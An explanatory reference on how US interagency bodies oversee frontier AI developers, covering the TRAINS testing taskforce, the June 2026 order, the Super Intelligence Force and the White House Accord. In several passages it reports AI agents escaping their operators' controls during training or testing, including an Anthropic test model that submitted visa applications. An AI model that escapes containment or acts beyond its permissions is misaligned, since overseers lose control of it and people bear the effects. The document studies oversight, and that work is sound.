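# Cross-ministry oversight bodies for frontier AI developers: membership, mandate and information exchange

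## What cross-ministry oversight bodies are and how to tell whether they work

A cross-ministry oversight body is a standing or temporary group through which several ministries or agencies act on one subject. Governments use such groups for food safety, border control and banking, and US officials call them "interagency" bodies. Several governments now have them for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these bodies pass information to people who act on it. Others are paper committees, which may meet but don't pass on any information that changes a decision. Readers can rarely tell from the announcement of a new body which kind it is.

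### Why one ministry is not enough

Different parts of government hold the knowledge and legal powers relevant to frontier models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests models. The National Security Agency works on cyber defence and gathers foreign intelligence. The Energy Department's laboratories employ nuclear weapons scientists, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer law, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in Commerce, administers export controls.

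Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model can write working attack code for the controllers that run water plants. A testing institute can repeat the result but probably does not know which plants use those controllers, though the cyber agency may. An intelligence service may know that a foreign group wants such code. The trade ministry may have a say in whether customers abroad get the model, and a consumer regulator could act if the developer had advertised the model as safe. None of these agencies can tell from its own information what the others need.

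Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, call this condition "shared regulatory space" and distinguish four ways in which US law produces it. Two agencies may have the same job, as the Justice Department and the FTC do in antitrust. They may do the same job for different products, as when the Agriculture Department regulates meat and poultry and the Food and Drug Administration regulates most other food. They may have different missions in the same place, as park managers and border police do along some stretches of the border. Or each may hold a veto, as when a power line across federal land needs approval from several agencies.

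Frontier AI looks most like the border case. The National Security Agency and the FTC both share in overseeing AI developers, though neither was founded to do so. A body for such a case has to win time and attention from agencies that have other work. The situation is not rare. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites a 2016 count by Farhang and Yaver, which found that the average US law gives authority to almost three executive agencies.

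The relevant offices could be merged into one AI ministry, but Freeman and Rossi doubt that mergers solve this sort of problem. Congress rarely agrees to them, a president cannot carry out large ones alone, and a merger may only move the disputes inside the new agency. Their main example is the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress assembled from more than forty agencies after the attacks of September 2001. Disputes over drug-trafficking cases continued, and government auditors warned of duplicated investigations and risks to officers' safety. This was an unusually large and hurried merger, so it doesn't prove much about a small AI office. But an AI ministry would still have to ask the intelligence services and the weapons laboratories for what they know, unless it absorbed them too. Keeping regulators separate also helps because one may catch a fault that another misses.

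### Four types of body, and their parts

The existing bodies differ most in what they produce. A *ministerial policy committee* brings together ministers or senior officials to settle the government's position. Its members can commit their departments but have little time for technical detail. An example from outside AI is the US Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. In a *technical testing group*, scientists and engineers from several agencies examine models, sometimes before public release (a pre-deployment evaluation). They produce findings, which have no effect until someone with authority reads them.

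A *board attached to a regulator* gives other authorities a voice in how that regulator applies a law. It usually cannot make decisions itself, but it works closely with an authority that can. An *incident review board* meets after a failure, reconstructs what happened and recommends changes. It depends on companies and agencies sharing their records when they have the most reason to withhold them.

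One arrangement can contain more than one of these. Three US departments that jointly administer a 2014 job-training law have politically appointed leaders at the top, a committee of career officials beneath them and nine working groups at the bottom. A problem that a working group notices has to go up two levels for a decision, which then has to be passed back down.

All types of oversight body have much the same parts. The mandate states in writing what the body must do, what it may demand and decide, and whom it answers to. The chair calls meetings and sets the agenda. Co-chairs share this work as equals, while a vice chair ranks below the chair. The secretariat is the permanent staff who prepare meetings, keep records, follow up on agreed actions and handle incoming information. Full members take part in decisions, observers attend without a vote, and advisers, who often come from outside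 government, give opinions. Disputes arise particularly over the security seat, which an intelligence, defence, police or cyber-security agency holds, and the civil-society seat, which is for someone from a consumer, rights or research organisation.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published a checklist for these parts. *Government Performance Management* (2023) lists eight practices for collaboration between agencies, with questions for each and a case from GAO's earlier audits.

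| Practice | What agencies should ask | A case from GAO's audits |
|---|---|---|
| Define common outcomes | What results do we want, soon and later? | Agencies promoting substitutes for radioactive materials had no agreed goals or measures |
| Ensure accountability | How do we track progress and judge people on it? | The Agriculture Department wrote the takeover of a biodefence laboratory into its leaders' performance standards |
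| Bridge organizational cultures | Do we use the same terms and compatible procedures? | Nuclear clean-up sites understood "research and development" differently |
| Identify and sustain leadership | Who leads, and how will leadership last? | The first months of COVID-19 vaccination fell short of expectations, and GAO pressed for a national plan |
| Clarify roles and responsibilities | Who does what, and how do we decide? | The three job-training departments set up the layered structure described above |
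| Include relevant participants | Is everyone with a stake or needed skill here? | Six agencies that work with the State Department on cyber diplomacy did not know it was planning a cyber bureau |
| Leverage resources and information | Who supplies staff, money and the means to share data? | Agencies giving food aid could not readily see each other's planned spending |
| Develop and update written agreements | Have we written it down, and who keeps it current? | State and Commerce had no method for updating the cables on one joint programme |

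GAO favors neither single nor shared leadership. A single leader speeds decisions and makes it clear who is responsible, while shared leadership gives more agencies a reason to care. GAO is firmer about members, saying that agencies should send people who can make decisions on their behalf and who attend regularly.

The list is based mostly on the opinions of experienced people. GAO updated its 2012 version by reviewing research published between 2017 and 2022 and interviewing nine specialists and six senior officials who had won a presidential award and led joint efforts. It then picked 58 of its own reports from a sample of 224 and coded them for examples. GAO did not compare groups that followed the practices with groups that ignored them. It also chose reports partly because they had applied the earlier version of the list, so the cases are better as illustrations of the practices than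 as tests of whether they work.

### How information travels, and where it stops

Information takes three routes. Developers send a government test results and incident reports, which are notices that a model or its security has failed in a specified way. Agencies share information with each other. Governments share it with foreign partners and the public, including companies that could fix a problem if they knew about it.

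Several proposals would join the routes at one point. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) describes a clearinghouse that would connect developers, US agencies and other companies when a model shows an ability with both harmful and defensive uses. In *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes that Congress require developers to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS would sort and distribute the reports, and named agencies would lead working groups on particular threats. The version published by the Federation of American Scientists adds that the plan is needed because no agency is clearly responsible for responding to particular AI-powered threats.

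#### From developers to government

Trade secrets are the first obstacle to sharing information. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that fear of exposing intellectual property leads to under-reporting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's safety framework, in which the company reserves the right to redact publications for this reason, among others. xAI adds that it "may notify" law enforcement in an imminent emergency if it judges this warranted. The evaluation gave xAI 25% for its commitments to share information with industry and government.

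Fear of liability is another barrier to sharing information. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists liability, antitrust law and contracts among the legal barriers, and suggests safe harbours, which legally protect those who share in good faith. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that no voluntary scheme is likely to bring out near-misses that could damage a developer's reputation, so some disclosure has to be compulsory. Both papers base their arguments on incentives and don't count withheld reports, which would be hard to do.

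Aviation suggests that reporting can be mandatory and still protect those who report. The EU's rules on aviation occurrences, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* offers as a counterexample, combine mandatory and voluntary reporting with de-identified reports and non-punitive treatment of reporters. This approach is less certain to work for AI. An aviation report without a name can be hard to trace because there are many airlines, but there are so few frontier developers that a technical description of a failure might identify the company by itself.

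Reports also stay with the first company that receives them. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which compares forms for reporting flaws in AI systems, found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when rival models could plausibly have the same flaw. Researchers who wanted to inform everyone often had to fill in many overlapping forms.

#### Between agencies, and outwards

The best figures on obstacles to information exchange come from cyber security. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) lists the obstacles that 21 federal and nonfederal bodies had met in sharing cyber threat information. Thirteen cited limits on sharing classified or sensitive information, and thirteen cited a lack of money and staff. Ten cited late information, nine a lack of voluntary sharing, nine information too vague to act on, and eight weak relationships. These figures concern threats to infrastructure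 such as water and electricity rather than reports on AI models, but the obstacles probably apply to both because many of the same agencies and secrecy rules do.

Classification can block information even between agencies that want to share it. CyberScoop's *Age-old problems to sharing cyber threat info remain, IG report finds* reports that, according to officials interviewed by an inspector general, some agencies could not move findings from classified systems to the unclassified ones that needed protecting. Justice Department officials also lacked the facility clearance to receive certain information. An agency in that position could be a full member of an oversight body and still miss its most important discussions.

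A different obstacle is the lack of an information gateway, a legal provision that permits one authority to pass protected information to another. Without one, an official who holds a company's confidential data may break the law by sending it to another ministry. The closest parallel in Freeman and Rossi is a 2005 agreement between the US energy regulator and the futures-market regulator, which sets out how the energy regulator can request proprietary trading data and who may see the data afterwards. Such an agreement organises how agencies use their existing legal powers but cannot give them new ones.

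Secrecy also limits what government shares with outside organisations, and the information often arrives late. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends that agencies and AI companies share threat intelligence with each other, but acknowledges that sharing some of it would expose sources or methods. A representative of one nonfederal organisation told GAO's auditors that the FBI had briefed it on a cyber threat about five months after the threat was identified. Information sharing may be worse for biological risks than for cyber security. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that government and industry have no established mechanism for sharing information about them.

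### A test of a working exchange

A body can look sound on GAO's checklist and still achieve little. In 2005, in response to delays to power lines across federal land, Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate the permits. The next year, nine agencies signed a written agreement that clarified roles and named a lead agency. According to Freeman and Rossi, it had little effect, and applicants still went to the agencies one by one. In 2009 the nine agencies signed a new agreement that gave the lead to the departments managing the land (or, for other applications, to the energy regulator), set timelines and required a single shared record.

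Freeman and Rossi think the second agreement is much better. Their reasons are persuasive, but they base them on the agreement's terms and had little time to see it work in practice. Their article is a legal analysis of statutes, court decisions and published agreements, with worked examples but no measurement of results. Freeman had also worked on several of the initiatives it describes while serving in the White House. The article is still influential in Washington, and the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, based a recommendation on it.

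An informal body can also be useful, so design on paper is a poor guide to whether a body works. Freeman and Rossi mention an informal group of career officials from several US departments who had met over lunch for twenty-five years to trade information and work out common approaches. A Transportation Department lawyer described the group as useful.

The test used in the rest of this reference therefore follows the information. It is this reference's own yardstick, and neither GAO nor Freeman and Rossi propose it. It has five parts:

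1. Reports arrive. In the water-plant case, the developer tells someone in government what its tests found.
2. They arrive in time, while an official can still affect the model's release or warn the plants. A briefing five months late fails here, however accurate it is.
3. They reach the members who need them. The cyber agency gets the technical detail, in a form its staff have clearance to read and permission to use.
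4. They change a decision: the developer delays the release, say, or the plants replace the controllers.
5. They produce an answer to the sender, who learns what the government did with the report, or at least that someone read it.

US law sometimes requires an agency to respond to advice from other agencies. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes pesticide rules, it must ask the Agriculture and Health departments for their views. If they reply in writing within thirty days, it must publish their comments with its response. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, an interagency committee recommends chemicals for the EPA to target. The committee cannot give the EPA orders, but the EPA must either act on its recommendations or publish its reasons for not acting. Responses matter to developers too, because a developer that hears nothing back has less reason to send its next report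 promptly.

Of the five, a changed decision is the hardest to establish. An official may read a report, weigh it properly and keep to the existing plan, and outsiders cannot distinguish this from ignoring the report. Secrecy makes this harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a US executive order that sets up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities, run inside government. Such a process could pass every part of the test without leaving a public trace, so outsiders cannot tell from a missing record whether it has worked or failed.

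## The US TRAINS Taskforce: agencies that test models together

In the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, technical specialists from several US agencies test AI models for abilities that could harm national security, such as helping to build a weapon or attack a power grid. The US AI Safety Institute, a small unit of the Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, launched the taskforce on 20 November 2024 and chairs it. The institute became CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

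### Members and mandate

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists founding members from four departments, in addition to the chair. The members are the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency (NSA) from Defense, ten national laboratories from Energy, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health from Health and Human Services. The Department of Energy's (2024) version of the announcement names the laboratories, including the three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia).

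Most of these seats cover security, and scientists hold the rest. The founding members include no consumer regulator, no export-control office and nobody from outside government. Companies, universities and other organisations belong to a separate NIST consortium, which grew to about 280 members. When NIST relaunched it in May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that the agency had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

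The taskforce's mandate is to develop evaluation methods and benchmarks (standard sets of tests), jointly assess national security risks, and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Each member provides its own experts and equipment. The announcement mentions no power to demand a model from a company, no deadlines and no specific recipient for the findings. On GAO's checklist, TRAINS does well on including relevant participants but leaves accountability undefined.

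The taskforce's survival was uncertain at first. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported in 2024 that Donald Trump's aim of repealing President Biden's AI order put the institute's future in doubt. The taskforce outlasted the change of government, and NIST says it had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. This figure is hard to compare with the founding membership because NIST does not name any newcomers or say whether two offices in one department count as two agencies.

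### How an evaluation runs

NIST's announcement does not describe a TRAINS evaluation of any single model from start to finish, so any account of the steps has to draw on descriptions of CAISI's wider work and of what the members can do.

Testing starts with a voluntary agreement, since CAISI has no legal power to obtain a model. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported in August 2026 that CAISI works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic began under Biden. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI, but the announcement then disappeared from its website. White House officials had told CAISI to remove it, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report. The August list suggests that the agreements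 remained in place after the announcement was removed.

Next the developer gives access to the model, and the version it provides affects what testers can learn. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters around them. If a model refuses to write attack code, testers learn that the safeguard worked, but not what the model could do for someone who got past it. To learn that, they need a version with reduced safeguards. Neither the TRAINS announcement nor the June 2026 executive order specifies which version the government gets, so this is left to each agreement.

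Specialists from the agencies then design and run tests in their own fields. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) named two representatives when it joined: Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads its investment in generative AI. Baweja expected to evaluate models before deployment and help determine whether people could use them for harm.

Some of this work has to happen on classified systems, because a tester checking whether a model can correct a mistake in a weapon design needs to know the right answer, which may itself be secret. The taskforce's members have suitable facilities. Horizon, which places technical experts in government, notes in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that the three weapons laboratories have classified facilities and that the Energy Department's supercomputing laboratories were the first to host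 frontier models in classified settings.

Developers receive the findings as feedback, which is one purpose of the voluntary agreements. CAISI also coordinates with other agencies, and it published some assessments until June 2026. The founding announcement does not specify which official receives a worrying result, or how quickly.

### What the June 2026 order added

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model that identified thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The Trump administration had been considering pre-release reviews of models since at least that spring, and an early draft of its executive order would have made them mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A May draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, while some industry officials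 wanted 14 days, and the signed order set the figure at 30.

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives developers a second way to work with the government, besides CAISI's agreements. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set through a classified benchmark. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days run up to the partners' access, which may come before public release, although news reports often describe them as running up to public release.

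| Task in the order | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmark and design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and Commerce through NIST |
| Decide which models are "covered" | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA and others in the Defense Department |
| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA |
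| Receive early access to covered models | "The Federal Government", with no agency named | Not specified |

The order does not mention CAISI. The agencies building the benchmark only have to consult NIST, although Tom's Hardware listed it as one of the builders. The White House added the Commerce Secretary to that consultation chain after the May draft, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. Commerce is not among those the NSA director consults before designating a model.

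The order names no agency to receive the models, so CAISI could still run the tests while the NSA decides what the results mean. Horizon cites reports that the NSA's AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the order takes no biological, chemical or nuclear testing away from TRAINS.

The order set off a dispute over who should test models. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials thought it directed a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the president's White House adviser on cyber policy, was among those who told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. OpenAI wanted CAISI to keep its role and argued for giving it more resources. The Journal's account relies on unnamed people, some of whom were probably parties to the dispute,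 but CAISI did stop publishing its assessments.

The framework for voluntary access is also secret. In early August an official confirmed to CBS News that it was final but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

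Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the benchmark questions could train its model to do badly on them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the testing methods may stay classified but wants the government to publish the threshold that triggers a review. She points out that export-control rules have long included published thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key. The comparison is a little generous, because a model's hacking ability is much harder to measure than the length of a key. Still, developers would know when to come forward if the government published even a rough description of the threshold, and deadlines and the rules for choosing partners don't seem to need secrecy.

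### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The clearinghouse handles flaws in ordinary software, not the AI models that find them. The White House announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, twelve days after the order's deadline. In the water-plant case, it would pass reports of a controller flaw from whoever found it to those who can fix it.

*White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes a platform shared by AI companies, security companies and operators of infrastructure such as banks and utilities. The participants coordinate their scanning so that two teams don't spend money looking for the same flaw, then check that each reported flaw is real. Engineers from industry and government rank the confirmed flaws by urgency and work on fixes. This matters most for open-source software, which is widely used but often depends on volunteers who lack the time or money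 to secure it.

A White House statement claimed that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities at a speed and scale never seen before, which outsiders can do little to check. The number of flaws received and the average time to a patch would be more informative, and officials could publish both without revealing any particular flaw. Cairncross said that developers of open-source AI models take part, but Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* noted that he did not specify which.

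Gold Eagle may also be useful to TRAINS. The NSA and CISA belong to the taskforce and help with the clearinghouse, so their staff could report to it any software flaws they find while testing a model. Whether they have done so is not public.

### The restriction on Anthropic

A developer that declines to share a model breaks no rule in the June order. The order's third section states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. However, the fifth section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and later in June 2026 Commerce used its export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

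Horizon describes the restriction as a limit on foreign access to one model, while De Mooy describes a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models. Both could be right if Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, though that is a guess. Commerce had lifted the restriction by mid-July.

The cause of the restriction is more contested. Security is the obvious explanation, as officials had worried for months about models that can carry out cyberattacks. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts more weight on a struggle for influence involving the former AI adviser David Sacks, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the article, Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to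 work with Anthropic on restoring access. The news agency UPI, which Financial Express cites, instead links the restriction to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the company's models. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

These explanations can overlap, since an official who distrusts a company is likely to see more danger in its products. The Transformer account is the most detailed, and it suggests that the decision was not made purely on technical grounds. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities, but the evaluations appear to have had little influence on the outcome. Much of this information is anonymous or second-hand, and none of it is a statement by Commerce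 of its reasons.

Whatever the cause, the episode makes cooperation less voluntary, because developers now know that the government can cut off part of their market at short notice, whether or not they have signed an agreement. The White House put milder pressure on OpenAI when it asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which then went to selected users for two weeks. De Mooy thinks the laboratories probably expect that resisting such pressure would hurt them more than complying, in which case the government will get its early access.

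It may get less candour from developers, though, because CAISI and the export-control office are both in Commerce. A developer could fear that a weakness it shows the testers will become grounds for a restriction. The June order requires confidentiality and protection of intellectual property, but it does not give AI developers the non-punitive treatment that the EU's aviation rules give to those who report.

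### Money, staff and control of the chair

CAISI does all this on a very small budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts it at $10 million a year. Transformer's figure for 2026 is about $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. Neither gives a headcount, but Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. The national laboratories and the NSA make up for some of this shortfall by lending specialists to TRAINS, if they can spare them.

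On 25 June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish CAISI in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. According to Transformer, the bill would authorise $20 million, the most that House spending rules allowed, and order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million. Establishing CAISI in law would make it harder to abolish, but the companies and the rest of government could still ignore its findings.

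Turnover has probably done as much damage as the lack of money, because a group that depends on agencies lending their experts needs a chair those agencies know. TRAINS has had three chairs in a year. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Fall took over and resigned about three months later. Arvind Raman, who runs the Commerce office above CAISI, has been acting director since August.

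Control is also moving out of Commerce. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Lutnick invited Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to co-manage CAISI around April. According to the same report, in October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials answer to those two men. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. By then Trump had also given the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, a coordinating role over AI that led to the Super Intelligence Force.

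In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could easily happen. The move brings the testers closer to decision-makers, and CAISI's distance from them was its weakness in the Anthropic case. But the National Cyber Director, who already advises the NSA on which models to designate, would now also supervise the people who supply the evidence.

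### TRAINS and the five-part test

Very little of what TRAINS has achieved is documented. CAISI's published assessments show that it tests models, but not what the other agencies contributed. The clearest joint product is a set of ten voluntary practices that CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they range from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting, and include notifying the government. All three agencies belong to TRAINS, but ExecutiveGov does not mention the taskforce, so they may have worked together without it.

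Two sources told Transformer that CAISI continues to test frontier models, and its agreements with the companies give it access that few outsiders have. Developers do submit reports, but at their own discretion, and the new incident practices don't change this because they are also voluntary.

PNNL's specialists expected to see models before deployment, and the June order offers up to 30 days for this. But in the Anthropic case, CAISI seems to have tested the model when it was already online, too late to affect its release. There may have been an earlier test that was not made public.

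TRAINS looks strongest on the third part of the test, whether information reaches the members who need it. Its specialists work on the same evaluations, so a CISA expert may learn of a dangerous result by helping to produce it. The NSA and the weapons laboratories can also handle material that NIST cannot publish. This assessment is based on the taskforce's design rather than its record. The official who complained of coordination problems with Commerce was describing CAISI's link to the White House, which matters because TRAINS makes no decisions.

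There is no public case of a TRAINS finding changing a decision. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is only suggestive, because American testers may have reported flaws that the companies could not disclose. The Anthropic restriction is better evidence, because the government made a major decision about a model that CAISI had tested, apparently with little regard for the results.

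Developers do seem to get feedback. CAISI's agreements include it, and the June order directs agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". OpenAI's public support for CAISI suggests that it finds the exchange useful, although a company might also prefer a tester that cannot delay its products. The public gets much less information than it did. In August members of Congress began asking why the assessments had stopped, and in November CAISI was still not publishing its research.

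## The US Super Intelligence Force: senior officials with a 120-day mandate

Unlike the TRAINS Taskforce, which has specialists but makes no decisions, the Super Intelligence Force consists of senior officials with direct access to the president. They have to get their technical knowledge from elsewhere. President Trump announced the group on 4 October 2026, and despite its name, it deals with AI in general. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an order of 29 September made "super intelligence" the government's term for AI and called for a proposed federal definition within 60 days.

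### Leaders and members

Trump announced the task force in a Truth Social post, which RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026) reprints. The post names four leaders: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the federal workforce. It doesn't rank them, which left unclear who would settle a disagreement, but the charter that the group later adopted reportedly makes Clayton the chair and the others vice chairs.

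The Hindustan Times names two more members, Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Its list may be incomplete. If the list is complete, the Commerce Department has no seat, which would be a serious gap because Commerce houses both CAISI and the export-control office.

The four leaders know companies and finance better than machine learning. All of them trained in law, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Clayton also has an engineering degree and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, during Trump's first term. Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael was Uber's chief business officer.

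Ferguson's membership gives the task force a consumer regulator, which TRAINS lacked at its founding. Clayton, the chair, is an intelligence official, so in the water-plant case members could ask the chair about foreign interest in the attack code.

The task force reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who had reportedly already stepped in over the Anthropic restriction. Because this reporting line is so short, a warning to the task force could, on the same day, reach someone with the power to act on it. It is less clear which staff would receive the warning and follow it up.

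### The charter and the division of work

The White House has not released detailed information about the task force, so outsiders know the charter from press accounts. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that members adopted it on 15 October at their first official meeting. The group has 120 days from then to report to Trump, which makes the report due around 12 February 2027. According to the Hindustan Times, the report should cover AI risks, cyber security, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The task force will also look at sectors including banking, energy, transport, farming and the water supply. This is a lot to cover in four months, especially since every leader already has a full-time job.

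The members have split up the work. Clayton and Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge by AI companies. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government about breaches. The task force also plans a committee of the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection.

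For technical advice, the task force commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The advisers will evaluate risks to cyber security and critical infrastructure, risks from biology and other "dual-use" applications, and what the White House calls "model control and accountability". Their report could help officials decide which failures to prepare for. But it is a one-off study, and the government would need Michael's system to learn that a particular model had escaped its test environment the night before.

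### The White House Accord

Trump signed the Accord on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of controls and notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

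The Accord had no timetable at first. On 3 December, task force members met the companies and agreed dates for each layer. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these dates.

| Layer | What each company has promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
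| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes 31 December as a deadline that the task force set for hiring auditors. But according to CNA's account of the White House statement, the companies agreed to the date, and the statement mentions no penalty for missing it. Even so, the dates improve on the original text because outsiders can now check whether a company has hired an auditor.

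The officials will find it harder to check what the auditor discovers. Under the four layers, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and nothing requires the company to send the findings to the government. If an auditor learned that a model kept getting out of its test environment, the board would hear about it, but the task force would hear only if the company chose to pass it on. The Accord therefore does much less to move information between developers and government than one would expect from its four layers.

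Each company also hires its own auditor, and the Accord sets no common test method, as Business Standard points out. Two auditors could reach different conclusions about similar models because they ran different tests. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which might reduce this problem later. These meetings probably won't help the 120-day report, since an auditor hired on 31 December would have about six weeks before it is due.

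The accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Trump signed it two weeks after mocking industry leaders who called for regulation.

### Getting developers to report

In the week of their first official meeting, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Developers had disclosed a series of agent breakouts that year, often weeks or months after they happened. According to Stan, the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

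According to the White House's account, carried by NDTV, the task force will develop "protocols and mechanisms" for early warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Members did not discuss any new laws or rules at that meeting, but the reported charter proposes examining whether the law should require laboratories to notify the government. Until that question is settled, early warning relies on the government's other means of pressure, such as the export control that Commerce used against Anthropic in June. When Commerce lifted the control, it said it "reserves the right to reevaluate", according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

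The task force met again on 12 November. Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cyber security information, according to an administration spokesperson cited by CNA. Members also discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, to report AI-powered attacks. One option was to let operators share details of attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law that protects some of this sharing was due to expire in December.

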